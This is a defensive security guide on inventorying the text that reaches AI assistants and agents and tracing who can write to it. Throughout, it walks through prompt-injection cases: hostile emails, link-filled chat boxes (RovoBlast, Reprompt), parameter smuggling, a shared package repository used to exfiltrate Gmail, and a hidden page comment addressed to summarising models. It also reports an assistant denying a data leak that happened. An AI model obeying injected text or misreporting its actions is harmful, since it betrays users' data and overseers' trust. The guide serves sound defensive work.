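# Mapping data flows to find attacker-writable inputs in retrieval-augmented and agentic AI applications

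## Why write access to an assistant's reading matters

Data-flow mapping for an AI application records which text the language model receives, which systems supply that text, and who can write to those systems. Security teams do this before testing an assistant because a language model can follow instructions in any text it receives, including text from people who have no account on the application and no authority over it. An attacker-writable input is any text reaching the model that someone outside the trusted group can create or change, either directly or through another system. Examples include emails to a company's support address, product reviews, and public web pages that an assistant opens while answering a question.

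### From a request to a context window

The context window is all the text a model receives for one response. The user doesn't see all of it, and often the developer doesn't either, so it helps to trace a request from start to finish.

Suppose an employee at a shop asks an internal assistant how long customers have to return damaged goods. The model did not learn the shop's policies in training, so the application uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents and places the best matches in the context window before the model answers. In a common design, software has already split the documents into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The application computes an embedding for the question too, picks the passages whose embeddings are closest to it, and combines the developer's instructions, the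 passages and the question into one text. The model generates its answer by continuing that text. If one of the passages came from a customer's email that someone had saved in the document store, the context window contains the customer's words along with the developer's instructions.

An agent is an application in which a model chooses and calls tools. Suppose the employee now asks the assistant to deal with a complaint about a broken lamp. The context window starts with the developer's instructions, a description of each tool (read a ticket, look up an order, issue a refund, send an email) and the employee's request. To call a tool, the model typically outputs a small structured object with a function's name and arguments, according to *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, an article by the security consultancy NCC Group. Ordinary code then makes the call, adds the result (here, the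 customer's ticket) to the window and runs the model again. The next output may be an order lookup, whose result also goes into the window, and the loop continues until the model writes a closing reply. After several rounds, the window may hold more text from outside than from the developer and the employee together, and the model bases its refund decision on all of it.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model later reads while working for someone else. Greshake and others gave an early demonstration in 2023. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) cites that work and models the attacker as an "external-content adversary", who controls web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets or code repositories that an application may later retrieve. This attacker needs no login and never prompts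 the model directly.

Early attacks could succeed with just a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, but the effective ones now resemble social engineering, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). One example from 2025 was an email that looked like a routine work message about a restructuring. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's mail, the assistant read the email, which steered it towards looking up an employee's details and submitting them to an outside address. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. Such attacks also affect other vendors. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability through which a single email made Microsoft Copilot exfiltrate files.

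### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection resembles an older software problem. If a program pastes a customer's name into a database query, the database may execute part of the name as a command. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the name separately, so that the database never parses the name as code. UT Austin's slides group prompt injection with this bug and with cross-site scripting, in which one user's text runs as code in another user's browser. NCC Group considers prompt injection similar enough to cross-site scripting that it prefers the name "cross-user prompt injection".

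Language models have no equivalent of the database fix. A model receives both the user's request and the attacker's text as tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text, and these tokens are of the same kind. Developers mark which parts of the input came from the developer, the user or a tool, and AI labs train models to give the developer's parts priority. This training makes a model less likely to follow a command in a retrieved document, but it can't rule that out, because the model processes all of its input in the same way. According to NCC Group, current models have no architectural mechanism for separating data from instructions, so an instruction to a model is closer to a suggestion. OpenAI, despite its commercial interest in saying otherwise, conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never go away completely, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection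 may never be fully solved*.

### Sources, sinks and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram of a system shows the people and outside systems around it, the programs that process data, the stores that keep it, and an arrow for each movement of data between them. A line called a trust boundary marks each place where data passes between parties or components trusted to different degrees. For an AI application, the diagram also needs sources, which are systems that supply text to a model, and sinks, which are places where the model's output has an effect, such as a sent email, a rendered link or a database write.

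nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, describes a layout small enough to draw in full. A data server holds protected information behind a backend API, an interface through which other programs make requests. The model can reach that interface, and so can a frontend API, which takes requests from users and forwards some of their text to the model. The same article has an example of a forum whose model summarises discussion threads. Put together, they look like this:

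```
forum member --->|
                 |   frontend API <--> backend API <--> data server
reader <-------->|        ^                 ^
                 |        |                 |
                 |        +----> model <----+
          trust boundary
```

A forum member posts a comment, which crosses the trust boundary at the frontend API and is stored on the data server, as intended. Later, a reader asks for a summary of the thread. The model fetches the thread from the data server (the source) through the backend API, so the stranger's comment enters the context window of the reader's session. The summary then crosses the trust boundary again to reach the reader's screen (the sink).

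Two points about this small diagram also apply to large ones. First, the data server is well inside the boundary, so a hurried reviewer could label its contents as trusted. The reviewer finds that strangers wrote those contents only by following the arrows back to a person. Second, the danger can grow even if the forum doesn't change. If a developer gives the model a function that changes account settings, the same comment now leads to a second and worse sink.

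### The least-trusted-input rule

NCC Group's rule is that a model reading from several sources deserves only as much trust as the author of the least trusted one. In its example, a model's context window holds a developer's fixed text, a user's question and public product reviews, so the model's output deserves only the trust one would give a reviewer, which for security purposes is none. Brauchler, the head of NCC Group's AI security practice, explains in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, the slides for a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, that models are "agents of the inputs they receive".

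A model should not have more permissions than the people who can write to its input. An agent that reads a public forum should have only the functions that forum members could use themselves, which excludes changing account settings, and a model that reads a standard user's data should not have an administrator's powers. Brauchler gives the example of an application whose model can fetch the weather, buy products, add friends and delete accounts. A user asks about the weather, and the weather service returns a forecast that includes an instruction to buy goods. Because the purchase function is available in the same context window, the weather service could spend the user's money, a risk nobody had considered.

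Output from a model that reads untrusted text is also untrusted. If a hostile review induces a model to write instructions into its summary, those instructions stay in the conversation history and reach the model again at the next turn. They can also reach a second model that takes the summary as input. NCC Group therefore holds that output from a model exposed to untrusted text must never enter the context window of a model trusted with sensitive operations.

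The rule works better as a worst-case assumption for deciding what powers to give a model than as a forecast of what the model will do. As a forecast it would usually be wrong, since OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. The rule is also restrictive. An email assistant reads mail from anyone who has its user's address, so under a strict reading it should have no function that a stranger should not have, and it could not search the rest of the mailbox. For systems that cannot keep untrusted input separate from such functions, NCC Group falls back on having a human confirm anything before it takes effect. OpenAI similarly compares the agent to a customer service clerk who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the clerk, so a separate system limits how much the clerk can give away.

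The rule leads to a search, whose objective Brauchler states as finding threat actors who can put data into sources they control and have it reach the sinks they want. He lists the candidates in a table of sources against sinks. Each attack requires a threat actor, a source that actor can write to, a route through the model, and a sink worth reaching.

### What a lower success rate changes

Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The rates for the preceding Opus model were 0.5% and 5.5%. Those figures are for the model without additional safeguards.

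A browser test in the same card gave attackers ten attempts in each of 129 environments. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which flag suspicious incoming text and block dangerous outgoing actions, they succeeded in none. That is too little evidence for the conclusion in the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% of environments. The result also comes from Anthropic's own product with both safeguards running, and a company that builds its own assistant on the same model does not get them automatically.

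Attackers are more likely to succeed if they keep trying. In the card's coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, and a scan of incoming text reduced that to 4 scenarios. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a rate of 0.2% becomes about 86% after a thousand attempts. The true figure could be far lower because real attempts are not independent, and an attack that fails once will often fail everywhere. Anthropic adds that its tests favour the attacker, who in practice does not know the target system and risks detection with each try. This is a fair point about a company's private assistant, but it is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise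 on it.

The choice of model matters more than any of this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised the most robust model 2.3% of the time and the least robust 94.3% of the time. A team that switches models to save money may greatly change how often attacks succeed, even if its data-flow diagram stays the same.

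Training a model to resist prompt injection also leaves gaps, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was weaker than the one trained on 4,282. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think much of the larger set repeated the same few tricks in new wording. Their own method, which rewards variety, cut the success rate of standard attacks to under 0.5%, but attackers who rewrote their text around 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of those 40 tasks.

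Filters can discard information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a detection tool, removes the whole of any email or document it flags. Under one attack in the same research, it blocked slightly more attempts than the new training method did, but the agent it protected completed the user's real task only 16.19% of the time. OpenAI doubts that filters catch well-developed attacks, because recognising one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

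An attack success rate of 0.2% may be an acceptable risk if the worst sink on a path is a slightly wrong summary. But that rate was measured on one model, against one set of attacks, at one date, while the permissions and connections that make up the path stay in place until somebody changes them. If the sink is a payment or a customer database, a team needs to know that the path exists, whatever the current rate is.

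### Three separate claims

"The assistant is open to injection through support tickets" sounds like one finding. It contains three claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

The first claim is that the input is writable: someone outside the trusted group can put text in a ticket. A tester can settle this without running a model, by checking permission settings and web forms and using a test account. The second claim is that the text reaches the model. It may well not, because a spam filter can drop the message, a converter can strip part of it, and a search over a million passages may return only five. A marker test can show that text gets through. In this test, the tester places a harmless unique string in the source and looks for it in the context window. The third claim is that the model acts on the text harmfully. Testing this takes repeated trials against a particular model with particular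 tools, to measure how often it happens.

In symbols, the chance of harm from an attempt is

P(harm) = P(written) × P(reaches the model | written) × P(harmful action | reaches the model)

The laboratories' figures concern the third factor. Anthropic chose its browser environments so that the model always saw the attack, which in effect sets the second factor to one. That is sound design for testing a model, but each organisation still has to work out the first two factors for its own systems. Removing a stranger's write access reduces the first factor to zero, whereas training only makes the third smaller.

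Keeping the claims separate also helps prevent a common misreading of failed tests. When a tester sends a hostile ticket and nothing happens, the model may have read the ticket and ignored its instructions, or the search may never have retrieved it. Teams often record the assistant as resistant in either case, but in the second, the next hostile ticket might be retrieved.

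## Listing everything the model reads

An input inventory is a table with one row for each piece of text that can enter the context window. A team makes it before asking which inputs attackers can write to, because it can't trace who writes to a field it hasn't noticed. The team finds the inputs by reading documentation, examining recordings of real context windows, asking the people who run the systems that supply the text and, where it has access, reading the code.

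### Documents and settings

The team first requests the architecture documents, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the definition of every tool and the settings of every connector. A connector is software that copies content from one system into another or exposes it to an assistant. For testers, nccdavid puts the most weight on documents that show which systems feed the model and which use its output, along with data formats and environment settings. nccdavid also lists the structure of the prompt, which is especially useful for an inventory because it shows which fields the application joins together.

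A company that buys its assistant usually can't read the vendor's code, but it can ask for similar documents. Atlassian, for example, offers a white paper on Rovo, the assistant in its work-tracking product Jira and its document product Confluence. The paper covers architecture, data flows, audit logs and access controls across more than 50 connectors. These documents describe the product in general, so the customer also has to export its own settings to see which connectors it has switched on.

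Tool definitions are worth reading twice, once for what each tool does and once for what it returns. Even a tool that seems to be only a sink, such as one that issues refunds, adds a result to the context window, perhaps an error message that quotes the customer's note on the order. Every tool therefore needs at least one row for its output.

### Recording context windows

Next, the team chooses a set of ordinary tasks and records the full context window for each. If the company built the application, the best place to record is the last point before the request is sent to the model. A developer can log the complete request there, or send it through a proxy, a program that passes traffic along and keeps a copy. The log has to include every call, because an agent dealing with one complaint may call the model six times, and some applications send part of the work to a second model with its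 own context window. Tool definitions, images and attachments are often in separate parts of the request, so a log of only the chat messages will omit them. The recordings may also contain customers' personal data, which is a reason to use test accounts and restrict who can open the files.

Even a complete log can differ from what the model receives. nccdavid points out that some systems ignore everything past a length limit, so a long field written by an attacker can push the developer's closing instructions past that limit. Providers can also add text. In the same article's example, OpenAI appeared to be inserting terms about ethnicity into image prompts to counteract bias in its training data. Users who asked for Homer Simpson got an altered character wearing a nametag with a garbled version of the inserted phrase. The users' own logs would not have contained that phrase.

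Recordings also cover only a sample of tasks, so they can miss fields. If a field appears in a fraction *q* of tasks, and the team records *n* tasks picked at random from ordinary use, the chance of missing the field is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 30 recordings, the team has a 21% chance of missing a field that appears in one task in twenty, and a 74% chance of missing one that appears in one task in a hundred. Reducing the 74% to below 5% takes about 300 recordings. An attacker may be able to trigger a rare task on purpose, so the team should also record tasks that exercise each tool and connector, including cases in which a tool fails.

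### Interviews, the diagram and the rows

The people who run a system that feeds the assistant often know about ways into it that the assistant's developers don't. In the shop from the earlier example, the developers know that a tool reads help desk tickets. The help desk's administrator may know that a returns form, a chat widget and a shared mailbox all create tickets, and that a nightly job copies product names into them from a supplier's catalogue. It helps to ask the administrator concrete questions: what creates a record, which fields people can edit later, what the system strips or shortens, which imports run automatically, and what has changed since the documentation was written. It also helps to have the administrator open a real record on screen, because it will contain fields that nobody thought to mention.

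The team can now draw the data flow diagram, with a separate box for each model call, and follow every incoming arrow back to a person or an outside system. Then it writes a row for each field on those arrows.

A single row for a whole system, such as "account database", would hide differences in who can write each field. nccdavid describes an application that builds a prompt from an account's description, username and balance plus the user's request, separated by line breaks. The customer writes the description but should have no control over the balance. By putting a line break and a false balance in the description, the customer may get the model to accept the false figure. nccdavid calls this parameter smuggling and warns that it can work even when the application filters its separators correctly, because a model interprets text instead of parsing it by fixed rules. An attacker may also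 reach another user's prompt this way, for instance through a list of friends that includes the attacker's username.

Three rows of the shop's inventory might look like this:

| Field | Source and owner | How and when it enters | Changes on the way | Evidence | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket message | Help desk; support operations | The ticket tool returns it when an employee asks about a ticket | Tool removes HTML and keeps the first 4,000 characters | Tool code; recording 7 | Customer; others to trace |
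| Attachment file name | Help desk; support operations | The ticket tool returns it with every ticket, even if the model never opens the file | None | Recording 7 only; documentation omits it | Customer; others to trace |
| Refund tool's description | Payment supplier's server; finance systems team | The application loads it at the start of every session | None | Recordings 1 to 30; connector settings | Supplier's developers; others to trace |

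The evidence column records whether somebody saw the field in a recording or remembered it in a meeting. The changes column records what a converter removes or keeps, which can determine whether hidden text survives conversion. The last column lists only the obvious writers for now.

### Open access and outside testing

NCC Group favours white-box assessments, in which testers get internal documents and talk openly with developers. According to nccdavid, this is because models can answer the same input differently each time, they respond slowly, and testers have to work through large amounts of generated text without good tools. Black-box testing, without inside information, is still possible but covers less for the same budget. Some attacks are so hard to carry out that interviewing the system's architect is a cheaper way to assess them than trying them. nccdavid wrote this in early 2024,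 and the lack of good tools has since become less of a problem, as Anthropic's use of automated attackers shows.

The argument for access to the code is stronger for an inventory, because an outside tester can show that a field reaches the model but can rarely show that it doesn't. For example, the tester can put a marker in the field and look for it in the answer, but if it doesn't appear, the model may still have read it and left it out. Someone who can read the code that assembles the prompt can often find out in minutes whether the field is included, and code analysis tools can trace some of the paths from fields to the prompt automatically.

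But insiders can share their developers' assumptions. If everyone who built the product thinks of the chat box as the place where users type, interviewing them won't reveal another way to fill it. Security firms found both of the main cases below by examining other companies' products. A sensible approach is to build the inventory with full access, then give someone who hasn't seen it a few days to look for inputs it lacks.

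### Asking the assistant

An assistant can quickly list what it can read, often in detail, but the list may not match what a particular company has connected. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes how the security firm asked Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, what it could read. Rovo listed Jira, Confluence, the code repository Bitbucket, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases, uploaded files, web pages and archives. Varonis adds that the full list is larger because customers can connect more than 50 platforms, a figure that Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* attributes to Atlassian's connector catalogue. Any one customer may have connected only a few of those platforms, so Rovo's list could be too short or too long for a particular company, and only that company's settings would show which.

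A model has no separate way to inspect the application around it, so when a tester asks it to list its inputs, it answers from the text in its context window, such as tool descriptions, and from what it learned in training about similar products. A saved memory that the application inserts only for certain questions may be missing from the context window at that point. Shostack (2026) warns more generally in *PHANTOM-B* that language models give plausible rather than accurate accounts of their earlier work.

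Such an account can be wrong. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* disclosed a hidden route from ChatGPT's code-running environment to the public internet. In one demonstration, a user uploaded lab results to a custom version of ChatGPT that the researchers had built to act as a personal doctor. When asked, the assistant said it had shared no data externally, while the attacker's server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment, according to Security MEA's *ChatGPT Data‑Leak Flaw Forces Rethink of AI Vendor Security*.

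The assistant's answers are still useful as leads. If an answer mentions an unlisted database, the team should look for the connector and confirm it in the settings or a recording. If an answer states that the assistant has no access to a listed source, that row stays in the table until someone finds better evidence.

### The dispute over notation

Security engineers disagree about whether conventional methods work for AI systems. Shostack argues that ordinary data flow diagrams can represent language models and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers without being extended. MCP is a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. His sample diagram uses familiar symbols for a client, a product's front end and a Llama model whose weights come from Hugging Face, a public repository. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, argues that traditional threat models miss AI-specific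 risks.

These positions are closer than they appear, because a threat model includes questions about what could go wrong as well as a diagram. For over 25 years, engineers have often taken those questions from STRIDE, a checklist that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Shostack concedes that STRIDE may not always deal with threats unique to language models. He supplements it with PHANTOM-B, a checklist for the parts of a system that contain a language model, which covers prompt injection, hallucination, over-reliance and five other threats. He therefore keeps the conventional diagram and adds new questions, which would answer much of a complaint about traditional threat models.

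Engineers who have never worked on AI can read and correct the ordinary diagram, and they often run the systems that feed the model. The diagram also covers the whole product, including mail servers and import jobs that an AI-specific drawing might omit. The warning from Trail of Bits is a good reason to review the finished diagram again and check whether the text on each arrow into a model could contain instructions.

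Neither approach produces a list of fields. An arrow labelled "ticket data" is correct in any notation, but it doesn't show the attachment's file name. Writing row numbers from the inventory on the arrows fixes this without new symbols. A team that has a language model draft the diagram should check the trust boundaries first. Shostack recalls that after a class had discussed the importance of trust boundaries, a student called a model's diagram "pretty good" although it had none.

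### Inputs that inventories miss

Tool descriptions are easy to miss because they look like configuration. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies the name and description of each tool. If another company runs the server, that company can change this part of the context window after the security review.

Lists of model inputs also often omit file names and metadata. A tool that lists a folder returns every name in it, including the names of files the model never opens. Document titles, calendar locations and image captions can reach the model in the same way. Web pages can also contain text readers don't see. Shostack's company site, for instance, has a comment containing a request that any language model summarising the page praise his training courses.

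Some assistants save notes from a conversation in memory and insert them into later conversations, so a sentence from a web page could reappear weeks later in a session where the assistant never opened the page. Varonis includes agent memory among the possible entry points for an attack. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence and the theft of private information from users' memories. An inventory needs one row for the stored memory and another for the process that selects what to save, because that process determines whose words enter the memory.

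#### A chat box that a link could fill

A row for the user's message normally names the user as its only writer, but Varonis found that an attacker could also put text in Rovo's chat entry through a URL parameter, the part of a link that passes a value to a web page. If a logged-in employee clicked the attacker's link, Rovo ran the text with the employee's permissions, and no warning or label showed that it had come from outside. The attacker didn't need the employer's organisation ID, because Atlassian redirected links without one to the user's default organisation. Rovo could then search company data and use its browsing agent to send the results to the public web.

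Varonis named the flaw RovoBlast and published it on August 7, 2026. Atlassian had already fixed it on its servers on July 8, and the reporter had validated the fix, according to The Hacker News (2026). In January, Varonis had disclosed Reprompt, a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that also turned a link parameter into a prompt. Links that fill in a prompt are a convenience feature, but two large vendors implemented them insecurely, so they are worth checking in any assistant.

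Recording context windows would not have revealed RovoBlast, because the window can look the same whether the user typed the message or a link supplied it. The difference is visible only in front-end code, web request logs, or tests that try links. The inventory should have separate rows for typed messages and messages that a link fills in, and the second row should list the link's author as a writer.

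Settings pages can also mislead administrators about what the model reads. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that still worked with Rovo's web search turned off, because it used a different tool to retrieve URLs. The Hacker News cautions that PromptArmor's report is the only source for the bypass and that the bypass's status is known only as of August 5. When a setting disables an input such as web pages, the row for that input should stay until someone has tested whether the model can still read it.

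#### A package store that accounts shared

On September 8, 2026, Check Point Research published Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes a data store that few people would think to inventory. ChatGPT runs code in containers meant to be isolated from one another. The containers Check Point examined had no ordinary internet access, but code often needs software packages, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal package repository built on Artifactory.

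Artifactory can attach properties (name-value pairs) to the files it stores. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that each container had credentials for fetching packages, which also let it change some of these properties. Check Point wrote a test property on a cached file from one ChatGPT account and read it from another. Containers that could not contact each other directly could therefore exchange messages through the repository.

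In the full demonstration, an attacker left commands in the metadata. The victim sent ChatGPT an ordinary message and got an ordinary answer, while the same session fetched a command, retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account and sent it to the attacker through the repository. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session through a prompt that the victim pasted, a shared conversation or a custom GPT's configuration. The headline of TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* omits this important condition. OpenAI has since decommissioned the repository.

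The metadata did not enter any context window during normal use, so recording ordinary sessions would not have revealed it. It still belongs in the inventory, because a model that can run code can read whatever its container can reach. For such agents, the team needs a second list that covers every network service the container can contact and what its credentials allow there, including writing. A service that many users' sessions can both read and write could carry data from one session to another, even if it is only meant to deliver software.

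A customer of a hosted assistant can't make this second list alone, but it can ask the vendor which internal services different customers' sessions share and whether a session can change anything on those services. Until the vendor answers, the inventory should have a row marked "unknown".

### Signs of an incomplete list

The clearest sign that the list is incomplete is text in a recorded context window that no row accounts for. A reviewer can take a few recordings, label each passage with the number of the row that accounts for it, and investigate any text left unlabeled. This text often looks unimportant, such as a date, a greeting with the user's job title or a line about the user's location. But each of these has a source, and a job title may come from a profile that its owner can edit.

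Token counts can reveal input that the log missed. Many model providers report how many tokens they processed for each request. If that number is much higher than the count for the recorded text, after allowing for formatting, the context window also contained something else, perhaps an image, a tool definition or text the provider added.

To estimate roughly how many new fields the next recording will contain, the team can also divide the number of fields seen in exactly one recording so far by the total number of recordings. If 8 fields have each appeared in only one of 40 recordings, the team should expect about one new field for every five further tasks. This is a version of the Good–Turing estimate, and it assumes that the next tasks will resemble the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover inputs such as the Artifactory metadata.

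Other signs are visible in the table. A row named "CRM" or "SharePoint" covers a whole system that nobody has yet divided into fields. A tool with no row for its output, or a connector that appears in the admin console but not in the table, points to missing rows. If the evidence column cites only documentation, nobody has checked how the system works today. If the assistant correctly gives a fact, such as yesterday's stock level for a lamp, that is in none of the listed sources and that the model is unlikely to have learned in training, it is reading something the team has not found.

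## Finding who can write to each input

The last column of the inventory lists only the obvious writers of each field. To complete it, the team has to find everyone who can add text to a field, including people who never use the system that holds it but write to another system that feeds it.

### Writer classes

A writer class is a group of people or systems with the same ability to write. Nobody can list every person who might email a support address, but one class covers them all. Seven classes are enough for most companies, and the table lists them roughly in order of the access they need.

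| Writer class | What a member needs | Where members can often write |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet | A connection | Public web pages, anonymous forms, links that fill in a chat box |
| Anyone with an email address | A mail account and the company's address | Shared mailboxes, calendar invitations |
| Registered customers | An account, and sometimes a purchase | Portal messages, profile names, reviews |
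| Partners | A business relationship | Supplier catalogues, shared folders, tool descriptions on their own servers |
| Other tenants (other customers of a hosted service that the company uses) | An account on that service, and a store that several customers' sessions share | Caches and package stores |
| Staff | A job or contract | Wikis, ticket notes, chat channels |
| Administrators | Elevated permissions | System prompts, connector settings, nearly everything else |

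The order is only approximate. If a shop lets people register without checks, anyone can become a registered customer within minutes. Opening an account on a hosted service can be just as quick, and other tenants come late in the table only because the provider ought to keep its customers separate. This separation failed in ChatGPT's shared package repository. The classes also aren't subsets of one another, since a supplier may have no customer account. The team therefore records a set of classes for each field instead of a single rank. It splits a class when its members can edit different things, for example when four employees can edit policies and the rest cannot.

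Which classes fall outside the trusted group depends on the application, though researchers often assume an attacker from the early rows of the table, as Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) do in *Ghost in the Agent*. An assistant that answers questions about the staff handbook can reasonably trust what staff write, but one that approves expenses can't, because the claimants are staff. Borrowing the trusted group from a research design is also risky. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats tool descriptions as trusted, which makes sense for tools that a company writes itself. That would be wrong for the refund tool in the earlier inventory, because the payment supplier's developers write its description on their own server.

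### What access lists leave out

Most systems have a page showing who may open a store, but those people are not necessarily the ones who can write to it. Read and write permissions also combine in opposite ways when a program merges data. Suppose a program joins two documents, one that Ana, Ben and Carla may read and edit, and another that Ben, Carla and Dev may read and edit. Under the scheme that Costa and colleagues use, only Ben and Carla may read the result, because only they could read both documents, but all four people could have contributed to it. A store can therefore have few readers and many writers, like a support mailbox that three employees can open but anyone can email.

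A list of the accounts that write to the store is more useful, but it may contain only a service account, a login belonging to a program that writes whatever other systems give it. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents' memories, describes a similar arrangement. The program that hosts the agent writes some entries at a user's request, the agent writes others on its own, and the host may hold signing keys for the user, the agent and any upstream tool with permission to write. A valid signature on its own shows whose key signed an entry but not who composed the words, since the signer may have copied them from an email.

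The team could skip much of this work if every record included its history. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each write to an agent's memory include the source type, the time, the authoring agent, the supporting evidence and the operation that transformed the content. Without the source and transformation, someone who checks the entry later can inspect only the content itself. Many business systems keep only a date and the name of the last editor, so the team has to reconstruct the rest from the data flow diagram.

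The first step is to list each store's direct writers, meaning the people and programs that can create or change its text without going through another store in the diagram. Permission pages show some of them. Others have access through web forms, import jobs, guest accounts, API keys or "anyone with the link can edit" settings. A group may also contain other groups, whose members need to be listed too. The list should include people who can grant themselves access, such as a manager who can add members to the editors' group. It also helps to note whether each writer can change existing text or only add to it. Someone who can only add documents could still add a second returns policy that contradicts the first.

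### The rule for transitive write access

Transitive write access is the ability to change a store by writing to another store that feeds it. Let D(v) be the set of direct writers of a store v, and let W(v) be the set of everyone who can write to v by any route. Then

W(v) = D(v) ∪ W(u₁) ∪ W(u₂) ∪ …

where u₁, u₂ and so on are the stores that feed v, and ∪ means that the sets are merged. "Feeds" covers any regular movement of text, whether a program copies it or an employee pastes it.

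The rule defines some sets in terms of others, so the team computes them iteratively. Each store's W(v) starts as D(v). In each round, the team adds to it the previous round's sets from all the stores that feed it. The team stops after a round in which no set changes.

The process always ends, even if stores feed each other in a circle, because rounds only add classes to sets, and n stores and k classes allow at most n × k additions. The sets stop changing after round n − 1 at the latest, since a class moves along one arrow per round and the shortest route between two stores never visits the same store twice. Every class in the final sets arrived by an actual route, which the team can trace on the diagram.

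Costa and colleagues merge sets in the same way in software that tracks data while an agent runs. Each piece of data has a label that can list its possible writers, and combining two pieces combines their lists. Applying the rule to a diagram covers every route the current design allows, including those no one has used yet.

Model calls belong in the diagram too, with an arrow from every input in the context window to the output. It is hard to tell which words of a prompt influenced which words of the answer, so Costa and colleagues by default give the answer the labels of the whole input. *Kairos* (2026) extends this rule to whatever an agent saves, so the location it writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Tracing labels this way can reveal unintended routes. For example, if a model summarises twenty customers' tickets in one conversation to save money,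 each customer could influence the summaries of the other nineteen.

### An invented retailer

This example uses an invented retailer, a simplified version of the shop in the earlier examples. Anyone can email its shared mailbox, and registered customers can write through a customer portal. Messages from both go to the help desk, where support staff add notes. A model summarises the tickets. Every night, a job copies the summaries of closed tickets into a knowledge store, along with policy documents that four editors maintain. An internal assistant searches this store to answer employees' questions. The only entry on the store's access list is the service account that runs the nightly job.

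```
email senders ----> shared mailbox ---+
                                      +--> help desk --> ticket summaries ---+
customers --------> customer portal --+        ^             (model)         |

|                             +--> knowledge store
support staff ---------------------------------+                             |
four editors -----> policy documents ----------------------------------------+
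```

In the calculation below, E stands for anyone with an email address, C for registered customers, S for support staff, P for the four policy editors and A for the service account. Administrators and developers can write almost anywhere, so the table omits them.

| Store | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | E | E | E | E |
| Customer portal | C | C | C | C |
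| Help desk | S | S, E, C | S, E, C | S, E, C |
| Ticket summaries | none | S | S, E, C | S, E, C |
| Policy documents | P | P | P | P |
| Knowledge store | A | A, P | A, P, S | A, P, S, E, C |

E starts in the mailbox, reaches the help desk in round 1, the summaries in round 2 and the knowledge store in round 3. A fourth round changes nothing, so the calculation is complete. Anyone with an email address can therefore write to the knowledge store, even though its access list names only one service account. The assistant will present what it finds there as company knowledge.

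Now suppose the retailer lets the assistant draft replies to customers, and the help desk saves the replies in tickets. This adds an arrow from the knowledge store back to the help desk, creating a loop. When the team repeats the calculation, it adds P and A to the sets for the help desk and the summaries, then stops as before. With the loop in place, deleting a hostile email may no longer remove its influence, because a reply based on it could already be in another customer's ticket, and the summary of that ticket will go back into the store.

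One missing arrow in the diagram can hide a whole class of writers. The shop's help desk also copied product names from a supplier's catalogue every night. Adding that import to the diagram shows that suppliers can write to the help desk, the summaries and the knowledge store, even if nobody at the supplier has ever contacted support.

Real systems have similar designs. *RAFT* (2026) describes a retrieval system for technical support that draws on closed cases, and *Before the Ticket* (2026) covers an assistant for users of high-performance computers, grounded in documentation and resolved tickets. *RAFT* cautions against treating a ticket's closure as evidence that it is useful. Closure is also poor evidence that anyone checked the text for safety, since an employee can close a ticket without reading all of it. *RAFT* also calls for removing or abstracting personal information before indexing,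 but this wouldn't remove an injected instruction that contains no personal information.

### Transformations that cut a path

Some arrows can't carry a writer's words, although the calculation so far has assumed that they all can. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010), a work on information flow theory, states formally that information can flow from u to v and from v to w while v blocks anything from u from reaching w.

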